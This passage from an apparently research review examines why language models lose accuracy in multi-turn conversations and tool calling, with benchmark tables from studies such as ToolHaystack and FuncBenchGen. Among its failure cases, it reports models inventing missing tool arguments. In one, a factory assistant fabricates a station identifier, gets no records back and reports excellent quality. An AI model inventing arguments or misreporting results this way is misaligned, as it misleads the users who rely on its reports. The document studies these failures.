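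The experiment tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten runs of every instruction in each condition. The function-calling task used instructions from the Berkeley leaderboard. The scores below show the percentage of correct results for nine of the models and the unweighted average for all 15.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 83.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 |
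| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |

In function calling, rewording the request made almost no difference, but spreading it over a conversation lowered the score by about 39 points. Across all six tasks, the sharded scores averaged 39% lower than the full scores in relative terms, while the concatenated scores were 95% of the full scores. The sharded scores were lower even though the model had the advantage of several attempts in that condition, and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

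These conversations were short, so neither dilution nor distance can explain much of the loss. In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into different numbers of shards, from two to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two shards, and splitting the instructions further made no major difference.

The models could still do the tasks. Laban and Hayashi compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th) for the same instruction. Good runs were 16% worse on average in the sharded condition than in the full one, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Most of this gap remained without the random sampling that models normally use to generate text. A model that gets the right answer in one run and fails in the next can evidently find the information at least some of the time.

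The model seems to answer too soon. In the coding and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it made it in the last fifth. A premature answer contains assumptions about whatever the user hasn't yet said, and the model tends to patch that answer when new facts arrive instead of starting again. Its later answers grew to between 20% and 300% longer than the single-message ones. The link between early attempts and low scores is only a correlation, and Laban and Hayashi couldn't check for it in function calling, because the models nearly always attempted a call in the first turn.

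Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished sharded conversations, replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. In function calling, this raised the average score by 22 percentage points, and all five models improved. To check whether shorter input was the reason, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original. On a subset of conversations from all six tasks, the average gain was 6.8 points with the long version and 6.9 with the short one. In these conversations, then, the gain came almost entirely from removing the content of the earlier replies rather than from shortening the input.

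The same edit lowered coding scores by 13 points, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one such replacement improved the result. How far back the reply was made almost no difference, and in Qwen3-14B, the one model they looked inside, neither did the amount of attention it received. That is awkward for any account in which attention weights alone determine what goes wrong. (Some of the individual effects are noise, since only 72% of the ones they retested came out the same way in all three runs.)

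Telling a model to ignore earlier replies may not stop them from reducing accuracy. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a second model that reads the history and writes out what the user wants. When this helper could see the first model's replies, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than when the first model worked alone. Telling the helper to rely only on the user's requirements did not fix the problem, so the system's designers hid the replies from it.

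Researchers disagree somewhat about what to call the failure. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misinterpret the user. This fits the early guesses fairly well, since a guess is an interpretation. It also fits the results of Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), who in *Found in Conversation* trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92–100% of their single-message performance, so whatever the cause is, it isn't a fixed limit of the architecture.

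Newer models have the problem too. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 percentage points lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition, and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower. The drop for GPT-4o was 19.3 points.

### How much repetition restores

If forgetting were the only cause, repeating the facts should solve the problem. Laban and Hayashi tried two ways of repeating them. In *recap*, the user adds a final message that restates all the shards. In *snowball*, each message repeats all the earlier shards and adds a new one. The scores are averages over coding, databases, maths and function calling.

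| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Recap closed 44% of the gap between sharded and full for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Snowball closed 31% and 18% respectively, although Laban and Hayashi describe its benefit as 15–20% in their text. Recap isn't practical as it stands, because an application can't know which message will be the last.

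The final message in recap contains everything in the concatenated one, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from before it. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower with recap than with concatenated, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. Only the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, can account for this gap. It is roughly half of the drop caused by scattering the information. Failed recall accounts for at most the other half, because the recap also gave the model one more try.

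Repetition did better in *FronTalk*, the web-page benchmark, where forgetting means that code for a new request overwrites a feature that already worked. GPT-4o lost 21.4% of its working features this way, and replaying all the earlier instructions cut this to 6.3%. Some of the remaining losses were conflicts in the code, which a reminder doesn't reveal. A program that tested the finished page against every past instruction, and had the model rewrite any code that failed, cut the loss to 0.4%.

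### Finding a value and acting on it

The recap result suggests that using a fact can be harder than finding it. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) allows a rough comparison. Nine models did three tasks, both in a single message and in a conversation with distractions. In the first task, the user starts by asking for answers of at most five sentences, and many turns later asks for something that invites a long answer. In the second, the model chooses the right tool for each request while the topic keeps changing. In the third, it extracts the final date, time and party size of a restaurant booking after the user has changed their mind or mentioned someone else's booking. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with a single message and then in conversation.

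| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-32B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to five sentences | 96 → 63 | 96 → 89 | 92 → 33 | 92 → 54 | 80 → 39 |
| Choose the tool | 100 → 99 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 77 |
| Extract the booking | 100 → 86 | 100 → 89 | 92 → 79 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 86 |

On average, scores fell least for finding the values and most for acting on an old instruction. (Myung also gives a pooled figure of 92% for extraction in conversation, which doesn't match the individual models' scores.) The tasks aren't strictly comparable, though, because the extraction task tells the model exactly which three values to look for, while nothing in the late request reminds it of the five-sentence rule. That request also works against the rule, so the model that wrote thirteen sentences about the Byzantine Empire may still have remembered it.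 The order also varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more on the booking than on the rule, and for GPT-4o choosing the tool was the easiest part.

A drop from 100% to 86% in extracting a booking is serious for tool calling, since one wrong date makes the call wrong. Competing topics also mattered more than length. Accuracy in choosing a tool fell from 98% when two tools were relevant to the conversation to 64% when five were, but it did not decline steadily between 6 and 15 turns. This is consistent with plausible distractors doing more harm than a long stretch of small talk.

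A much larger study more carefully separates finding information from using it. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the sharding method to systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a model. They turned 750 questions that each require combining several facts into conversations, and tested ten models with seven search methods. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

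When the search used everything the user had said so far, scores fell by an average of 5.1 points from the full condition to the sharded condition. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but still lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B, which ranked fifth on full questions, lost only 0.7.

Rewording mattered much more here than in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. For six of the seven search methods, it lowered scores more than scattering the clues across turns did. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, lost 11.7 points when the question became a list of clues, then regained 5.2 when the clues came one at a time, because each turn gave it another chance to search. A clumsy rephrasing that a language model could usually handle may hurt a keyword search. So when a tool's argument is a search query, a model can presumably recall the right fact and still get poor results if it words the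 query badly.

Handa and Azad then looked at pairs of conversations in which both versions had found every passage needed for the answer. The sharded version still scored 11.6 points lower, because the model failed to combine the information in those passages.

### Cutting the history down

If old text does harm, removing some of it should help, and sometimes it does. In *FronTalk*, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 42.0% of the tests with a limit of 30,000 tokens, 44.6% with 20,000 and 47.8% with 10,000, all far below the 76.1% it scored when it got all the instructions in a single message. The experiment used only 12 dialogues, and it isn't entirely clear what the limit applied to. The discussion describes a smaller context window, but the caption to the results describes a limit on the model's output. If the caption is right, the experiment didn't trim the input, though shorter outputs may have helped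 by leaving less old code in the history.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined real chats and found that 36.4% of the user's later messages made sense without the history. Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often maintained or improved the quality of its answers. In one chat, the user asked for a plot with one method and later told the model to use another, but the model carried over a setting that only suited the first. It wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context.

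This remedy is most likely to backfire in tool calling. In the sharded tasks, the user's messages contain every fact the model needs, so deleting the model's replies loses nothing essential. In a real tool conversation, an order number may exist only in a tool result. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* reports that every model tested on τ²-bench scored 0% when only the user's messages were kept, which removed the tool results as well.

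## Choosing among competing, changed and missing values

Keeping the whole history avoids the losses that trimming can cause, but the model then has to choose among everything in it. How hard that is depends largely on how many old values would fit the new call.

Suppose that a user books a hotel in Lisbon from 14 to 17 May, and later in the same conversation books one in Porto from 21 to 23 May for a colleague. Many messages afterwards, the user asks for a parking space at "my hotel". The correct call is

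```json
{
  "name": "reserve_parking",
  "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon", "start": "2027-05-14", "end": "2027-05-17"}
}
```

The history contains hotel dates for both Lisbon and Porto, so the model has to match each pair of dates to the right booking. If it mixes them up, it will make a valid reservation for the wrong week. If the rest of the conversation had been about recipes, the history would contain only one pair of hotel dates, and the model could find the right ones just by looking for dates. If the user later moves the Lisbon trip by a day, the history will contain three pairs, one of which is out of date. If the parking tool also requires a number plate that nobody has given, the model should ask for it.

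### Rival values and unrelated text

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a text that changes a variable's value several times and asked for the current value. They added unrelated lines to control the length, so that they could compare texts with and without old values. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the variable had had only one value. At the same length, its accuracy fell as the number of old values rose, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and models of around 70 billion parameters tolerated more changes. They still made mistakes with 64 old values, but answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it contained no old values.

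The softmax formula suggests a reason. Leave the unrelated text aside, and suppose that the current value scores $g$ points more than each of $k$ old ones. Its share of the attention is then

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + k}$$

With a gap of 2 points, the current value's share is 0.88 against one old value, 0.48 against eight and 0.10 against 64. The old values can together outweigh the current one even if none of them does so alone. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer transformer in which this share is also the probability of a correct answer.

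Guo and colleagues took failed runs of Qwen2.5-7B and swapped in internal components from matched runs that succeeded. Swapping the components that attract attention to the old values closed 49% of the gap between the failed and successful runs. Swapping those that attract attention to the current value made the answer worse. Even when the model answered with an old value, it evidently still had the current one, because a simple classifier could read it from the model's internal state with an average probability of 85%.

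Mentioning an old value again can make a model more likely to answer with it, even when the user says that it no longer applies. When Guo and colleagues moved such a reminder closer to the question and kept the messages otherwise identical, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either condition. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), an earlier test of repeated updates, telling models to forget the previous values of particular keys made interference from old values worse.

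*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, old values interfered with the recall of new ones more than new values interfered with the recall of old ones. People usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

### ToolHaystack

Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested these problems in tool calls in *ToolHaystack*. They collected over 13,000 real web services, chose a target tool for each test, and looked for other tools that shared an argument with it, as a hotel booking and a flight search may share a date. Language models then wrote a series of short sessions. The user states the needed values in some sessions and only alludes to them in the last, with a phrase such as "the one I used before". Sessions about unrelated tasks come in between.

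The 453 conversations cover three types of scenario, each at two levels:

- *Context recall* requires either one earlier fact or several facts from different sessions.
- *Information shift* involves a value that the user has since changed, either openly or by implication.
- *Missing context* requires a value that nobody has given. At the easier level the history contains nothing like it, and at the harder level it contains something similar.

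The model receives the whole conversation and descriptions of the right tool and four similar ones. *Call accuracy* is the number of correct calls divided by the number required, shown in the table as a percentage. For comparison, Kwak and colleagues also wrote short conversations for the same target tools, with all the information within a few turns and no distractions. The average covers only the six long scenarios. The scores are the same in the first version of the paper, from May 2025, and the version published at the EMNLP conference that November.

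| Model | Short | One fact | Several facts | Changed, explicit | Changed, implicit | Missing, easy | Missing, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5-Preview | 72.2 | 71.0 | 53.9 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 24.7 | 42.1 |
| Grok-3-beta | 66.7 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 52.8 | 54.8 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 27.9 | 31.8 | 36.3 |
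| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 63.4 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.6 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-large | 57.4 | 59.1 | 54.1 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 20.3 | 23.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 28.6 | 16.5 | 5.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.1 | 57.0 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 12.9 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 52.7 | 55.8 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 29.1 |
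| xLAM-2-32B | 69.8 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 26.9 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 53.9 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.6 | 34.4 | 30.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 70.4 | 23.7 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| watt-tool-8B | 63.0 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

Kwak and colleagues emphasise GPT-4o's fall from 83.3% in short conversations to 35.9% overall, but only part of that fall concerns recall. GPT-4o scored 63.4% when it needed one earlier fact and 50.0% when it needed several. Conversations with changed or missing values lower the average further. Amazon Nova Pro and Mistral-large did slightly better with one distant fact than in the short conversations. Six of the 15 models did better when they needed several facts than when they needed one, but the several-fact category has only 52 conversations,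 so most of these reversals could be chance.

The short conversations are a rough baseline. The results table labels their scores as Berkeley leaderboard scores, but the text describes a test that Kwak and colleagues wrote themselves. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/54, which fits a small test of their own much better than the leaderboard.

Length probably doesn't explain the losses. Kwak and colleagues report an average of 32 turns, although their detailed statistics list averages of 50 to 79, probably because those count each message separately. But the turns are very short, and the dialogue averages only about 900 to 1,550 tokens, depending on the scenario. The tool descriptions add another 6,400 to 10,800, which makes a typical input about as long as the shortest conversations in *LongFuncEval*.

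Adding sessions still lowered accuracy. GPT-4.5-Preview scored 56% with one distractor session and 32% with 20, and Grok-3-beta and DeepSeek-V3 also declined. At the benchmark's average of about 100 tokens per session, the extra 19 sessions would add only some 1,900 tokens, too few for dilution to explain much of the decline. They also shouldn't have contained rival values, because the instructions for generating them ruled out any tool whose parameters overlapped with the needed ones. Perhaps a larger number of separate tasks lowers accuracy in itself, as it seemed to when Myung's models had to choose a tool among competing topics. Accuracy might well fall more steeply with Porto-style distractors, which *ToolHaystack* doesn't test.

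The results for distance are weaker evidence. Kwak and colleagues grouped the models and counted the sessions between the source and the final request:

| Sessions in between | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 94.4 | 41.7 | 61.1 | 75.0 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| General open models | 83.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| Models fine-tuned for tools | 33.3 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

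The first two groups did best when the source was in the adjacent session, which Kwak and colleagues interpret as a strong recency bias. At greater distances the scores go up and down, and the fine-tuned models did best at the greatest distance. The small number of test items probably explains this. Every score for the nine closed models is a multiple of 1/36, and every score for the two groups of three open models is a multiple of 1/12, as expected if each distance had only four conversations. The scores of all three groups also rise and fall at the same distances, so they may mostly reflect which sets of four conversations were easy, and they can't establish how accuracy changes with distance.

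Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the call had mixed effects on the five models Kwak and colleagues tried it on. The overall average rose by one or two points for three models and fell for the other two. All five improved at combining several facts, by 11 points on average (GPT-4o went from 50.0% to 69.2%), and improved a little on implied changes. None improved at recalling a single fact, and four did worse on the harder missing values. Reasoning seems to help models combine facts but not notice when one is missing.

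The three models fine-tuned for tool use did about as well as the others in short conversations, but two of them did much worse in longer ones. ToolACE-2-8B averaged 9.3% and watt-tool-8B 5.3%. Kwak and colleagues suggest that these models had learned from tidy examples and did not generalise to messier ones. Size may also matter, because the larger xLAM-2-32B recalled facts about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three fine-tuned models scored zero on missing values, as did Llama-3.3-70B, a general model.

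### Values that the user has changed

No model got more than 40% of the changed-value calls right in *ToolHaystack*, even though only one argument changes in each conversation. In the template for the final session, the user also asks for "the latest I gave you", which should make the task easier. Kwak and colleagues do not break down the errors in this scenario, so some of the wrong calls may have used the current value but contained a mistake elsewhere. The comparison between explicit and implicit changes is also doubtful because the labels may be swapped. The published template for explicit changes asks for an unannounced update, while the one for implicit changes asks for an announced update.

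Newer models are much better at returning the current value after a simple change. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini did so on all 36 prompts that contained 256 old values, whereas GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of those prompts.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested changes separately from other events in a conversation. They took problems with known answers and invented a conversation history for each, so that the user's final request always matched the original problem. The user might *reveal* a missing detail, *revise* one (such as changing a restaurant's location from New York to Brooklyn) or *switch* to a related task, such as booking the restaurant after finding it. Each event happened twice. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent.

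| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveal only | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revise only | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switch only | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revisions alone lowered GPT-5.5's score by at most four points, and in coding the score rose by two problems out of 50. Switches lowered it far more in maths and database queries, while in web search, revealing details gradually lowered it the most. A switch resembles a long dependency because the new task keeps some values from the old one and drops others. Models did reasonably well immediately after a switch but worse if the user then revealed or revised something else, which suggests that they had trouble combining the inherited values with the new ones.

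Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Even when the user restated the full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with switches rose only from 65% to 75%, below the 80% it reached with a single message. Because the study scores final answers, it provides only indirect evidence about the arguments of tool calls.

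Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, did include tool calls, adapted from the Berkeley leaderboard. They also tested a case that Tack and colleagues left out, in which the user proposes a change and then decides against it. In their maths example, a shopper who wants four bags considers two instead, then either accepts or rejects the idea. In another version, the user clarifies the original number without proposing a change.

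Across all four kinds of task and eight models, an accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and a rejected one by 8.1, compared with the same conversation without the interruption. The new errors often contained the rejected or replaced value. But clarification alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so much of the loss came from the added conversation. In the 104 tool-calling tasks, the three interruptions lowered average accuracy almost equally, from 45.6% to 41.8% with an accepted change, 40.9% with a rejected one and 41.5% with clarification alone. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about seven points with either kind of proposal, while Sonnet 5 lost none. Spreading the request over several turns lowered accuracy far more than any of these interruptions, since the same models averaged 94.8% when they received it in one message.

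Strong models still fail when they have to work out the current value from many successive changes. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 slots, and asked which parcel was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's failures were replies that reached the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly. The task is closer to tracking changes than to recall, because no single line of the log contains the answer, and it is much harder than handling a user who changes a hotel date three times.

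### A distant reference and a recent distractor

Users sometimes refer to something from much earlier without naming it, when a more recent item fits the words just as well. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes this among six kinds of difficulty in a benchmark of 209 Chinese dialogues. In one example, a rule in a customer-service conversation sends refund requests with evidence to a dispute-review queue. A dozen turns about other requests follow. The last of these requests is from a customer resubmitting a document, and it takes the ordinary route. The user then asks, "Does it still go that way?" The expected answer is about the refund requests. A model that answers about the resubmitted document scores zero, even if the rest of its reply is good.

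Grok 4.5 did best on these references with 78.0 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76.6. GPT-5.5 scored 69.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.9, and the lowest score was 20.8. All five models tested both with and without extended reasoning scored higher with it, by 4 to 13 points.

The benchmark tests resolving references and tracking changes separately, and they seem to be different skills. In one change-tracking task, a monthly price goes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99, before the user asks for the complete price list. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.4 on change tracking but only 49.9 on references, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8 on change tracking. Ye and colleagues attribute Gemini's lower score to its own earlier replies, which kept outdated values in the conversation.

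The scores are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Ye and colleagues picked the 35 reference tasks from 700 candidates partly for their difficulty. They describe the references as reaching back 20 or more turns, but these dialogues are only 18 to 21 turns long, so most of the distances must be shorter. None of the tasks involves a tool call. The customer-service question is also ambiguous, since many people would take "it" to mean the request just mentioned. If the answer determined where a real refund went, the model would do better to ask the user what "it" meant.

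### Missing values and invented arguments

When a value was missing, models in *ToolHaystack* usually made one up. In one conversation, the user asks for a list of web domains and says to use "the page number we talked about last time", although nobody has mentioned one. GPT-4o-mini wrote page 3, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote page 1. The expected answer marks the number as missing.

Kwak and colleagues sorted the errors in these scenarios into wrong tools, wrong values taken from the conversation, and values that appeared nowhere in it. Invented values made up 79% of closed models' errors at the easier level and about 65% at the harder one, compared with 80% and 77% for general open models. The share was lower for fine-tuned models, mainly because so many of their errors were wrong tools. Wrong values taken from the conversation made up only 5–8% of the errors in every group. That may understate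 the risk of such errors in conversations with similar parameters, such as two hotel bookings, because the distractor sessions were supposed to contain none.

The test probably encourages models to invent values. Under its published prompt, the model must output only a call, include every parameter, and fill in default values for optional parameters the user hasn't mentioned. It can't ask a question. The page number 1 that DeepSeek-V3 supplied was a default value, so the model may have been trying to follow the prompt. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of how often the same models would guess in an application that lets them reply in words.

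Other work suggests that models do invent missing values, though. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an earlier benchmark, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to fabricate plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking. *System 1 agents* (2026) found invented values in roughly 6% to 18% of the calls by five recent open models with reasoning switched on. When a request lacked a required value, Qwen3.5-27B invented one 31 times and used one written elsewhere 7 times. Six other agents in the comparison never invented a value, but each used a value from elsewhere between two and six times.

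An invented argument can be harder to notice than an invented fact, because the tool's reply is genuine. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant, based on Qwen3-32B, that was asked about defects at a bonding station. It invented an identifier for the station, and the database returned no matching records. The assistant took this to mean there were no defects and reported that quality was excellent. In an experiment with 72 calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers when the schema accepted any text. A schema that listed the valid identifiers would have blocked the invented ones, but not a valid identifier for the wrong station.

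A model should not ask about everything it lacks. It should first check whether a tool can supply the value, as a staff-profile tool can supply an office address, and whether the parameter is optional and has a sensible default. If a required value is still missing and nothing in the history suggests one, asking is the only sound choice. If the history does suggest one, the decision depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the best candidate is right, $C$ the cost of a wrong call and $q$ the cost of interrupting the user. A question is worthwhile when

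$$(1 - p)\,C > q$$

At $p = 0.9$, the model should ask whenever a wrong call would do more than ten times as much harm as the interruption. A weather forecast for the wrong city rarely does that much harm, but cancelling the wrong hotel easily could. When there are two good candidates, the model can name both ("Lisbon, 14 to 17 May, or Porto, 21 to 23 May?") so that the user can answer with one word. In practice, $p$ is hard to estimate because models seldom show uncertainty when they retrieve the wrong value.

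Even strong models struggle to withhold an action until its conditions are met. In another part of *Hy-MultiTurn*, a user at a drug company lists the formal events that must happen before anyone quarantines a batch. None of them happens, but a manager asks for a table of quarantine actions. The right reply records what is known and what is still pending, and leaves the actions out. Ye and colleagues found that all 22 model configurations scored between 49.8 and 64.8 out of 100 on such tasks. Extended reasoning, which had helped every model with distant references, changed these scores by less than three points and lowered one slightly.

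## Carrying tool results through a chain of calls

A tool's result often becomes an argument of the next call, whose result may feed another. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) studied such chains in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* using FuncBenchGen, a program that generates tasks of a chosen length and difficulty. Each task is a single turn in which one request leads to many calls. The model has to reuse earlier values, but the user never changes the subject and the history stays fairly short, so the results apply to long conversations only by analogy.

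GPT-5 solved most of the tasks that required five functions but few of those that required 20. Forgotten values explain only part of this drop. Far more often, the models called a function before obtaining its input.

### A hidden graph of functions

Every function in FuncBenchGen has a made-up name, takes one or more three-digit numbers and returns another. The output of one function is the input of another, and these links form a directed graph without loops. The model doesn't receive the graph. It receives some starting values, the name of a target variable and a list of functions, and it has to work out the links from the descriptions. These give each variable a type and a subtype. Many variables can share a type, but each subtype belongs to only one, so there is always exactly one right match. (Matching by variable name made the tasks too easy.)

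A function returns the right number only if all its inputs are right. Otherwise it returns a random number and no error message, so a wrong call looks just like a correct one.

Maekawa and colleagues varied the number of functions a task required, using 5, 10 or 20. They also varied the *depth*, which is the number of links in the longest chain leading to the target. At depth 1, every other function feeds directly into the last, and at the maximum depth, the functions form a single line. The list of available functions also included 0, 10, 20 or 40 irrelevant ones, some of which could accept the output of a required function.

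The following small task is invented but uses the same format. The user gives the value `mfmjsy = 731` and asks for `bujxye`. Each pair of syllables in the table is a type and a subtype.

| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `func_yep` | `mfmjsy` | beo/dej |
| `func_ayj` | beo/dej | wdc/uqq |
| `func_kos` | wdc/uqq | ral/min |
| `func_tuv` | beo/dej and ral/min | `bujxye` |

Working backwards, `bujxye` comes only from `func_tuv`, which needs two values. One of them comes from `func_kos`, which needs the output of `func_ayj`, and so on back to 731. The correct sequence is

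```
func_yep(731)        → 412
func_ayj(412)        → 958
func_kos(958)        → 267
func_tuv(412, 267)   → 604
```

and the answer is 604. The last call is a small long dependency, because 412 came from the first call and two other numbers have arrived since.

A model can go wrong in several ways. After the second call, it might write `func_tuv(412, 958)` before it has a ral/min value, get back a number such as 139, and report that as the answer. After the third call, it might write `func_tuv(958, 267)`, using the wrong number for a value it does have. It might also make an earlier mistake by calling `func_kos(412)`, which returns 871. If it then writes `func_tuv(412, 871)`, it fails even though it has recalled both numbers correctly.

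### How success falls with the number of functions

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved, averaged over all depths and all sets of irrelevant functions. Each model attempted 200 tasks with 5 required functions, 450 with 10 and 500 with 20.

| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
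| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These models all date from 2025. The limit on calls was twice the minimum, which left some room to recover from a mistake. GPT-5 made about 10% more calls than necessary even when it succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, made only about one call on average before stopping in its failed runs, so it is very unlikely to have forgotten anything.

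With 10 required functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the tasks at depth 1 but less than 30% at most depths from 4 upwards. Depth 1 is still a fair test of carrying values, because the model can call nine functions in any order but must then pass all nine results to the last one.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better when the functions formed a single line than at middling depths. Anand, Wang and Du (2026) suggest a possible reason in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* They show that changing depth necessarily changes the number of correct call orders, which falls from 40,320 for eight independent operations to one for eight in a single line. A deeper graph gives the model more chances to call a function too early, but in a single line each new result leads to just one next function, so the model has less to decide.

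### Whether errors compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the simplest account of failure in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, then it completes $n$ steps with probability

$$p^n$$

GPT-5 scored 72.5% with 5 functions, which implies a $p$ of about 0.938. Each doubling of the number of functions should square the success rate, giving 53% with 10 functions and 28% with 20. GPT-5 actually scored 38.2% and 15.0%.

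The formula counts any error as a failure, so it already covers cases where one wrong number makes every later result wrong. GPT-5 did worse than the formula predicts, so it must have been less reliable on each call in the larger tasks. This would happen if each mistake made the next one more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports such an effect when models track a changing state in their own reasoning.

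But the larger graphs were also deeper. The average depth was 2.5 with 5 functions, 5 with 10 and 10 with 20, and since GPT-5 did so much worse on deep graphs, greater depth could account for the whole shortfall. The shortfall also appears only in the step from 5 to 10 functions. Squaring 38.2%, GPT-5's score with 10 functions, gives 14.6%, almost exactly its score with 20. If earlier mistakes kept causing later ones, we would expect a second shortfall between 10 and 20 functions. There may be one that the averages don't show, because shallow graphs stay fairly easy at any size and raise the average score.

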